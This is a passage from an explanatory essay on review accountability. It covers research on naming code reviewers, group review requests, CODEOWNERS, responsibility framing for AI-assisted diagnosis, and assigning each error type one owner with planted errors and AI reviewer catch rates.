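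Engineers at Meta can ask a whole team to review a code change instead of choosing a reviewer. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that team members were leaving these reviews to each other. In a trial, they randomly divided 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When an author in the test group sent a change only to a team, Meta's software also assigned it to one person, chosen at random from its three highest-ranked reviewers. The ranking depended mostly on how much time each candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they usually received. In the control group, only the team got the request.

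Naming a reviewer reduced the time in review by 11.6%. This measure includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer, but not the time its author spends revising it. To check whether the named reviewers rushed, Rigby and colleagues also tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, and found no significant difference. One engineer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, so the researchers examined changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant change in how long those took. Meta then adopted the system for every change that an author sends only to a team.

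The trial was large and randomised, so naming a reviewer almost certainly caused the faster reviews, but it is less clear why. Rigby and colleagues attribute the result to the bystander effect, but the assignment also saved the team from deciding who should do the review, and it picked somebody who probably knew the author's work. Better choice of reviewers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in an earlier trial on 82,000 changes, Meta made its recommendations much more accurate without significantly changing the time in review. A further trial could show teams the three recommended names without assigning anyone, to test whether the suggestion alone has the same effect.

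The trial measured speed, not how many errors reviewers found. A named reviewer who starts sooner and looks for just as long may find only as many faults as whoever would otherwise have done the review. Viewing time can show that a review was rushed, but the circuit-board experiment suggested that it cannot show whether the reviewer was paying attention. *Nudge* (2020) describes a Microsoft system for speeding up overdue pull requests. Its developers argued that reminders would not affect the quality of reviews, but left testing this to future work.

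Meta's results fit the incentive models' predictions. In the volunteer's dilemma, naming one person settles who should act, so work should start sooner. In Holmstrom's model, naming someone does not by itself give anyone a reason to work harder, and the named reviewers did not spend significantly longer on each change. The trial did not add individual feedback, which had kept up the effort of people working in pairs in the control-room experiments.

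### Group requests at Firefox

One study of code review did count errors, and its results favour groups. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,318 changes to the Firefox web browser. About a third went first to a group, any of whose members could do the review, and most of the others went to named individuals. About a quarter of all the changes later caused a regression, meaning that they broke something that used to work.

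After adjusting for the size of the change, the author's experience and other factors, the odds of a regression were 30% lower for group requests than for individual requests. If a change had a 28% risk after an individual request, its risk after a group request would be about 21%. The two kinds of request took almost the same time.

Group requests did not attract more reviewers than requests to a named person. Both led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews, so one person usually did the review. The main difference was who chose that person. Kucera and colleagues suggest that group members who pick a change themselves may be better suited to it than the reviewer its author would have picked. Some Firefox teams delete the group request once somebody has taken it, so that nobody else spends time on it. A group request can therefore also produce a single responsible reviewer, who volunteers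 for the job. Several developers also said that their teams block a change until the group has approved it, so ignoring the request can delay the change but not let it through.

The study was not randomised, so the groups may have received safer changes. Automatic rules assign changes in certain files to particular groups, and authors also choose groups when they don't know whom to ask. About 4% of changes went to both a group and a named person, the closest match to Meta's arrangement. The odds of a regression for these changes did not differ significantly from those for changes sent only to individuals. These results are a reason not to assume that Meta's faster reviews caught more errors, though they don't show that naming a reviewer does harm.

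### Owners listed in a file

GitHub lets a project list the owners of particular files in a CODEOWNERS file. When someone proposes a change to one of those files, its owners automatically receive a review request. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, analysed 844,492 pull requests from 222 projects that had adopted this feature. For 139 of these projects, they could compare how much reviewing named individuals did in the years before and after adoption.

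| Reviewers | Change in review actions per pull request | Share of review actions before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | +26% | 20% | 25% |
| Main authors of a file who were not named | −28% | 45% | 32% |
| Everyone else | +26% | 35% | 43% |
| All | +2% | 100% | 100% |

Main authors here are people who wrote at least 5% of a file's lines. The named owners reviewed more and the main authors reviewed less, while the total amount of reviewing stayed about the same. The new list may have shifted work from the main authors to the owners. But people who were neither named owners nor main authors increased their reviewing by the same 26%. Perhaps the main authors were becoming less active for some other reason and everyone else was making up for it.

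Lulla and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to isolate the effect of adopting CODEOWNERS. They fitted one trend line to the owners' activity before the project adopted it and another to their activity afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the adoption date. If nothing else changed at that moment, the gap is an estimate of the effect of adoption. Owners' reviewing rose abruptly at the adoption date.

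The weakness of this design is that projects choose when to adopt CODEOWNERS. A project might adopt it because it has hired more maintainers or expects more contributions, and either could increase reviewing without any list of owners. There are signs that something like this happened. Pull requests in the 139 projects rose by 27% from one year to the next, and the owners began to write more pull requests of their own at the time of adoption, which the list does not require.

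Lulla and colleagues left out the month on either side of adoption so that preparations for the new system would not distort the results. This is sensible, but it also removes the observations closest to the adoption date, on which the method depends most. Comparing the projects with similar ones that had not adopted CODEOWNERS would help separate its effect from general growth, but the researchers had not collected pull requests from such projects.

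Named owners also did not always take part. In the median project, among 120 with enough data, an owner approved 41% of the relevant pull requests. A project can require this approval through a separate setting, but GitHub does not publish that setting's history, so the researchers could not tell which projects had used it. They also did not count the faults reviewers caught or missed.

### A name without a change in the work

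Outside software, England's National Health Service required practices in 2014 to give every patient aged 75 or over a named, accountable general practitioner (GP), or family doctor. The policy was meant to help patients see the same doctor more often and to reduce emergency hospital admissions. It suits a regression discontinuity design better than CODEOWNERS does, because nobody can choose when to turn 75. *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care* sets out a plan for such a study.

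*The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) compared how care changed for patients over 74, whom the scheme covered, and for slightly younger patients, whom it did not. Patients in both groups became a little less likely to see the same doctor each time, with no significant difference between the groups. Emergency admissions rose more among the older patients, though this may be because health declines faster at that age.

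According to *Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care*, most patients in the UK were already registered with a named doctor, so the main change was that practices now told them who it was. *Sustaining named GP continuity requires organisational change* found that the success of a similar scheme in Finland depended on how local practices carried it out. These schemes were meant to improve continuity of care rather than catch errors, but a firm could easily repeat the English mistake by writing a colleague's name beside "references" while leaving that colleague the same hour to review the whole report.

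### Doctors who share responsibility with an AI

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they know how much of the responsibility is theirs. They recruited licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed the answers of 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After each diagnosis, they saw the conclusion and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

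Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. One group read that physicians were fully responsible for the diagnosis. A second read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third saw cues about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
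|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal sharing | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Cues at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already assume this about their own diagnoses. Sharing responsibility equally may have reduced accuracy, but the difference from the control group was not quite significant (P = .07). The cues at points of disagreement clearly helped in this experiment, adding about one correct diagnosis in every ten.

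Each group had only 24 people, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller than those measured. The data are compatible with full responsibility adding or removing almost one correct diagnosis in ten, and with the cues adding between about half a diagnosis and two. The physicians also knew that no patient would suffer and nobody would sue them, so a statement about responsibility may have affected them less than it would in a hospital.

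Diffusion of responsibility could explain the poor results of equal sharing, but Liu and Wu did not ask the physicians how responsible they felt and acknowledge that this explanation is untested. The cues may have worked simply because a message that appears at the moment of disagreement prompts the physician to stop and think again. A comparison group that saw a neutral request to recheck the case at the same moment would show whether mentioning responsibility mattered.

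Physicians in the equal-sharing and cue groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than those in the other groups. Yet the cue group ended up 22 percentage points more accurate than the equal-sharing group. If the groups began at about the same level, as Liu and Wu report, the physicians who saw cues must have been better at telling when the AI was right. It would help to know how often GPT-5.2 was right, but Liu and Wu did not measure this.

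They also report the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.04 with the cues, 0.15 in the control group and 0.38 with equal sharing. They define the gap separately for each diagnosis, but a figure as low as 0.04 would then require physicians to have almost no confidence in their wrong answers. More likely, they compared average confidence with average accuracy. If so, equal sharing left physicians much too sure of themselves, though the figures don't show whether anyone knew which of their answers were wrong.

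A more basic limitation for any team that checks work is that the design closed a case without a second look when the physician and the AI gave the same diagnosis, even if both were wrong. The cues therefore could not help with errors the two shared. They would not have helped with reference 41 either, because neither the AI checker nor the colleague objected to it.

### Overloaded owners and colleagues who stop looking

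The best-supported effect of naming one reviewer in these studies is that reviews finish sooner. CODEOWNERS may also have changed who reviews the work, but the evidence for this is weaker. None of the studies shows that reviewers catch more errors after being named, and there are two reasons to fear that the team as a whole might catch fewer.

A named reviewer may have too much to do. Firefox developers said that without group requests, the same few experts would get most of the reviews, and newer colleagues would have less chance to learn. The median project in the CODEOWNERS study listed only one individual owner. Lulla and colleagues warn that a sole owner could delay the whole project, but they did not measure whether this happened.

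In a separate trial with 28,000 authors, Meta moved less busy reviewers up its list of recommendations to spread the work more evenly. The workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by 18%, far less than the 73% fall in a test on past data. Authors often passed over a less busy person who lacked the right expertise and chose someone further down the list. To avoid overloading its experts, an organisation may therefore have to train more of them as well as change how it assigns reviews.

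The other danger is that everyone except the named reviewer stops checking. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, so that together they catch 75%. If naming one of them raises that person's catch rate to 60%, the other must still catch at least 37.5% for the team to do as well as before. If the other stops checking, the team catches only 60%, but anyone who measured only the named reviewer's catch rate would think the change had succeeded.

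Meta's trial can't show whether this happened, because Meta did not count the errors reviewers found. A company could repeat the trial with planted errors and, before using the code, remove any that reviewers had missed. It would send each change to a team and, for a random half of the changes, also name one member as the reviewer. It could then count the planted errors that the named reviewers and their colleagues each found, and compare both counts with the results for changes sent to the team alone.

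## Giving each type of error one owner

When a firm names one reviewer for a whole piece of work, the other readers may stop checking it. Dividing the checking by type of error could prevent this, because each reader would be responsible for something. In the report example, the colleague might be responsible for errors in the references and the manager for errors in the argument.

### Owning a document and owning a type of error

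A manager who signs a report has to answer to the client for anything wrong with it. The owner of a type of error has a narrower duty. The owner of references, for example, is responsible for whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, but not for the arithmetic. The CODEOWNERS lists in software projects assign responsibility more like the manager's, because the owner of a file has to look for every kind of fault in it.

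A firm can use both kinds of ownership. The manager still signs the report, but first confirms that each owner has finished, instead of repeating all their checks.

When everyone checks everything, a firm can learn very little from an error that gets through. Suppose three readers each independently catch 70% of bad references. If a bad reference gets past all three, each can truthfully say that missing three in ten is normal. The firm can't tell whether all three misjudged the source or none of them opened it. If one reader had owned the references, the firm would know whose check to examine and could ask that person whether they opened the source and how much time they had. The error alone would not prove that the owner was careless.

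Shared checking can also make it hard to notice that a reader has stopped looking. If three independent readers each catch 70% of bad references and one falls to 20%, the share that all three miss rises from 2.7% to 7.2%, which a firm with few errors might not notice for years. The same fall in a sole owner's catch rate raises the share missed from 30% to 80%. But at either rate, a sole owner misses far more errors than the three readers would. Ownership reduces errors only if owners catch much more than they would as one reader among several, or if the others keep looking.

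### Reviewers who each looked for different faults

The most direct evidence comes from software inspection in the 1990s. Before programmers write a large program, they often describe what it should do in a document called a requirements specification. Several reviewers read it separately, then meet to compile a list of its faults.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested whether it helps to give each reviewer different faults to find. They put 48 graduate students into teams of three, and each team inspected specifications for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Some reviewers had only a general list of fault types, and others all used the same detailed checklist. In the remaining teams, each reviewer followed a step-by-step procedure for one class of faults: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions,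 or missing and ambiguous functions.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. The table shows averages of their results for individual teams.

| Share of known faults that teams found | General list | Shared checklist | Separate fault classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37% | 33% | 51% |
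| Professionals | 26% | 16% | 38% |

Giving each reviewer a separate class of faults produced the best results among both students and professionals, although the professionals' averages each come from only four inspections. Students assigned a class found more of the faults in it than reviewers using the other methods did, and about as many of the other faults.

In these experiments, the reviewers with separate classes of error also had better instructions, and the step-by-step procedures might have helped just as much if every reviewer had followed all three. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, compared such procedures with short checklists focused on the same viewpoints and found no evidence that the step-by-step guidance mattered. This makes the division of work only slightly more plausible as the cause of the gain, because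 both groups had focused instructions.

The team meetings did not help. Among the professionals, they uncovered an average of 5.0% of the faults for the first time but left out 6.7% that somebody had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of reporting some faults, or that reviewers forgot them. An owner who keeps a record of every suspected fault until somebody resolves it could prevent some of these losses.

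### Replications that found no advantage

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues divided the work by viewpoint instead of by fault class. One reader read as a tester, another as a developer and another as a user. The tester, for example, wrote a test for each requirement and checked whether the document gave enough information to run it. The 25 participants were developers from a NASA software laboratory, and the documents contained planted errors, including 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine.

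The researchers combined individual results into simulated teams. Teams with three different viewpoints covered the documents better than teams using NASA's usual method, but everyone used the usual method first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) describes a repeat of the fault-class experiment in Italy, which found no evidence that separate classes helped. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) lists five experiments on fault classes: two found an advantage, two found none, and one found an advantage only for the cruise control specification. The two that found an advantage were both run in the United States, where cruise control was more common and participants knew the notation better, but the data could not show whether this explained the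 difference.

Regnell and colleagues then asked 30 Swedish students to read as users, testers or designers. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many faults they found or in which ones. If a tester and a user find the same faults, giving them different viewpoints does not help the team find more faults.

A later meta-analysis, *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009), found no clear benefit overall. On requirements documents, teams with different viewpoints did better than teams without instructions but worse than teams with checklists. It also found strong signs of researcher bias.

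The comparison with checklists matters most for an office, since a firm can easily give every reader the same checklist. The fault-class experiments and the meta-analysis have conflicting results on this comparison, so it is uncertain whether dividing up the errors helps a team find more of them. The experiments also did not test ownership itself, because reviewers were told what to look for but were not held accountable afterwards for missed faults.

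### The method step by step

A firm could still combine the more promising parts of this research with findings from other trials. Nobody appears to have tested the following method as a whole, and several of its steps are proposals based only on reasoning.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List error types from past escaped errors | Proposal |
| Measure each checker's catch rate for each type with seeded errors | Tested as a way to measure, but not as a way to choose owners |
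| Give each type one human owner, with the automated check as that owner's tool | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Name an owner for errors that are not on the list | Proposal |
| Add a second, blinded check only where an error would do severe harm | Blinded checks tested; limiting them to severe harm is a proposal |
| Trace each escaped error to its owner | Proposal |
| Measure again when the AI model changes | Tests show that catch rates change; the benefit of measuring again is untested |

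The firm can start its list of error types with corrections it has issued and complaints from clients. It helps to define each type by the action that would reveal the error. "References" is too vague, because it could mean checking the format, confirming the source exists, or reading the source to see whether it supports the text. "Open each source and compare it with the sentence that cites it" makes the colleague's mistake in the report example much less likely.

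Catch rates can guide the choice of an owner for each type of error, but the owner also needs enough time and knowledge. Naming an owner is not enough to make that person more accurate. Naming someone sped up reviews at Meta, but telling physicians that they were fully responsible for a diagnosis made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

The AI tool should send its comments about references to the owner of references, who decides what to do about them and tells the others which sources somebody has opened. Otherwise the comments may go unanswered. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 open-source projects and found that 85% to 87% of conversations started by AI reviewers ended after the first comment. Projects adopted 16.6% of the changes AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from humans. Many of the unused suggestions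 may have been poor, but without an owner it is hard to tell whether anyone considered them.

Any list of error types will have gaps. Porter and Votta estimated that their three procedures addressed only about half of the faults that the shared checklist covered. Somebody therefore has to read the whole report for unlisted errors, and the manager may be a natural choice. This person can also decide who handles an error that fits two types.

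A second, blinded reader is worth adding for a drug dose or a figure on which the client will base a large investment, but rarely for the spelling of an author's name. The owner is still responsible for that type of error, so it remains clear whom to ask.

When an error gets past review, the firm should find out whether its owner skipped the check, ran out of time, or looked and missed it. If no owner was responsible for that type of error, the firm should add the type to the list. It should use the findings to fix the process, not to punish people, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide errors.

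### Planting errors to measure a checker

Threat image projection, in which airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, is probably the most developed use of seeded errors. A message tells the screener that the weapon they reported was fake, or shows them the one they missed. The system records each result, so supervisors can see how often each screener catches each kind of threat.

This gives screeners the individual feedback that kept up people's effort in the control-room experiments, and it continues throughout their careers instead of for a single session. But a gun is harder to see edge-on or beneath a laptop, so a fair comparison needs many images of similar difficulty. Screeners may also learn to recognise artificial images that don't blend in well.

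A firm has to plant errors by hand or with software. The safest way is to plant them in a copy of the report and transfer only the corrections of real errors to the original, so that no planted error can reach the client. The reviewers should know that the firm does this, but not when or where.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reader's catch rate. If a reader catches seven of ten planted omissions, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. A firm that plants three or four errors per report would need to combine results from dozens of reports before comparing two readers.

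A firm can also use planted errors to estimate how many genuine ones remain. Suppose the owner of references finds eight of ten planted errors and also finds 12 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 15 genuine errors, so about three remain. Regnell and colleagues describe another method, capture-recapture, which estimates the number remaining from the overlap between different reviewers' findings. A firm can't use this method for any type of error that only one person checks.

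Planted errors may be easier to find than genuine ones, because a genuine error seemed right to the person who wrote it. Planting many at once also makes errors more common than usual, which tends to raise catch rates. The results are therefore more useful for comparing types of error, or the same reader at different times, than for predicting exactly how many errors will go unnoticed.

### Which faults AI reviewers catch and miss

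Studies from 2026 show why a firm should measure its AI tool separately for each type of error. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. They fixed half the bugs before merging the change and half afterwards. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, while the best result from a model available five months earlier was 47.7%.

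This is far better than the best result in CR-Bench-v2, which used a different set of cases. The AI reviewers' performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. A published catch rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the tool on the firm's own work.

The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if the changed lines alone were enough to reveal it. For example, a reviewer that caught half of the other bugs would catch about 72% of these. The odds of catching a usability problem were less than half the odds of catching a functional bug. Human reviewers were better than the AI reviewers at catching problems that would make the code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

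The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their attempts but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the programmer had written in both the comment and the description that it worked as intended. An AI tool that judges a citation from the sentence around it could make the same mistake with reference 41. The owner should make sure the tool compares the sentence with the source.

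Yang and colleagues calculate that humans and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that people working with the AI would still find every bug they found without it. If they found only a random half of those bugs, the total would be about 77%. The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.17 between the humans' misses and the AI's. This is much lower than the 0.56 between leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test, but the true correlation is probably higher than 0.17 because Yang and colleagues' test excludes bugs that nobody found.

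AI reviewers have different weaknesses when they check prose. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, three AI reviewers repeated none of the 38 concerns humans raised about invented content in instruction files. One praised a file for describing the folder structure correctly, although a human had pointed out that a folder mentioned in the file did not exist. The three together repeated only one of 146 human complaints that a rule was trivial or had little value. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers of scientific papers tended to lose track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files. Owners of omissions and unsupported inferences should therefore expect less help from a tool than owners of arithmetic errors, unless the firm's own tests show otherwise.

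A new model can be better overall but worse at one owner's type of error. Yang and colleagues found that some model changes improved the total even though the new model missed 8.9% of the bugs in the test that the old one had caught. Changing to Claude Opus 5 was safer, with losses of at most 1.2%. The researchers recommend that teams build tests from their own past bugs and repeat them as models change. Changing the tool's instructions is also a reason to retest, because a prompt for more comprehensive comments helped several models but made little difference to Opus 5.

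### A report with 100 planted errors

To compare shared and assigned checking, suppose a firm plants 100 errors in a long test report: 40 bad references, 30 wrong figures, 20 unsupported inferences and 10 omissions. An AI tool checks the report first, then a colleague and a manager. All the catch rates in this example are invented.

The tool finds 50% of the bad references, 60% of the wrong figures, 20% of the unsupported inferences and none of the omissions. This leaves 58 errors for the two readers. In shared checking, both readers look for every type of error, and each catches the given percentage of the errors that reach them. In assigned checking, the colleague owns references and figures, the manager owns inferences and omissions, and neither looks for the other's types of error. The readers spend the same total time in both arrangements.

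| Type | Planted | Left by the tool | Shared: each reader catches | Shared: escaped | Assigned: owner catches | Assigned: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad references | 40 | 20 | 30% | 10 | 80% | 4 |
| Wrong figures | 30 | 12 | 50% | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Unsupported inferences | 20 | 16 | 50% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| Omissions | 10 | 10 | 30% | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | – | 22 | – | 18 |

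Assigned checking lets through four fewer errors than shared checking, and the whole gain comes from references. The colleague no longer has to assess the argument, so they have time to open the sources. Here the colleague catches 80% of the bad references that the tool misses. If that rate were below about 64%, assigned checking would let through more errors than shared checking.

Giving each type of error one owner also lets through two more unsupported inferences, which might do the client more harm than six bad references. If each reader still noticed a fifth of the errors that the other's check missed, the total would fall from 18 to about 15, but five unsupported inferences would still get through. If unsupported inferences could do severe harm, the firm could add a blinded second check for them alone. A second reader who caught half of the six that the manager missed would leave about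 three.

The firm also learns more from missed errors when checking is assigned. In shared checking, ten bad references get through and nobody in particular has to explain them. In assigned checking, the colleague missed four of the 20 bad references that the tool had left, as the firm would expect from someone with an 80% catch rate. If the colleague missed 12 in the next test, the firm would know whose check had changed and could ask why.

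Suppose a new version of the tool finds 90% of the wrong figures but only 40% of the bad references. It now finds 47 of the planted errors instead of 42, so it looks better. But 24 bad references reach the colleague instead of 20, and the colleague may need more time for them.

### Tunnel vision and errors that fit two types

An owner who concentrates on one type of error may overlook an obvious error of another type. The evidence is mixed. Porter, Votta and Basili's students did not seem to miss more of the other faults, but Bamber and Ramsay's auditors did worse when they looked for only one type. The firm can reduce this risk by asking owners to report any other errors they notice. The owner of that type of error then has to deal with the report.

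Some errors fit more than one type. Suppose a report gives sales growth as 30%, the cited source gives 13%, and the recommendation depends on the higher figure. This is a bad reference, a wrong figure and an unsupported inference, so three owners might each leave it to the others. A simple rule is that whoever notices the error first is responsible for it until another owner explicitly accepts it. If everyone misses it, the firm can trace it to the check that would have exposed it most directly, which here is comparing the sentence with the source.

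The rule works less well for errors that a reader can find only by comparing several parts of a report. Every citation and figure may be correct, yet the conclusion may ignore an assumption in an appendix. More than half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' open-source test, and over three quarters of those in the private code, were not visible in the changed lines alone. The person responsible for unlisted errors therefore needs time to read the whole report, and should not just wait for the other owners to send problems.

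### Owners without time, and machines that cannot answer

Assigning an owner can easily become a way to choose in advance whom to blame. If comparing a source with the text takes five minutes, checking 60 references takes five hours. With only one hour, the colleague could check 12 references chosen at random and say so in the report. But if three of the 60 are bad, a sample of 12 has only about an even chance of including any of them. The firm would be accepting that risk, and the manager who set the time limit should answer for it.

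Owners also need the authority to delay the report. A junior analyst who finds an unsupported claim may be unable to make a director remove it. If the director overrules the analyst, the record should show that the director accepted the risk. Otherwise the analyst would have to answer for the director's decision.

A human can be responsible for a type of error even when a machine does most of the work of finding it, because the human can still answer for how the firm uses the tool. But the owner is not to blame for everything the tool misses. If it missed one wrong figure after performing well in recent tests, the owner might have done nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues think AI reviewers can work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm, and that an accountable human should make the final decision on anything more serious.
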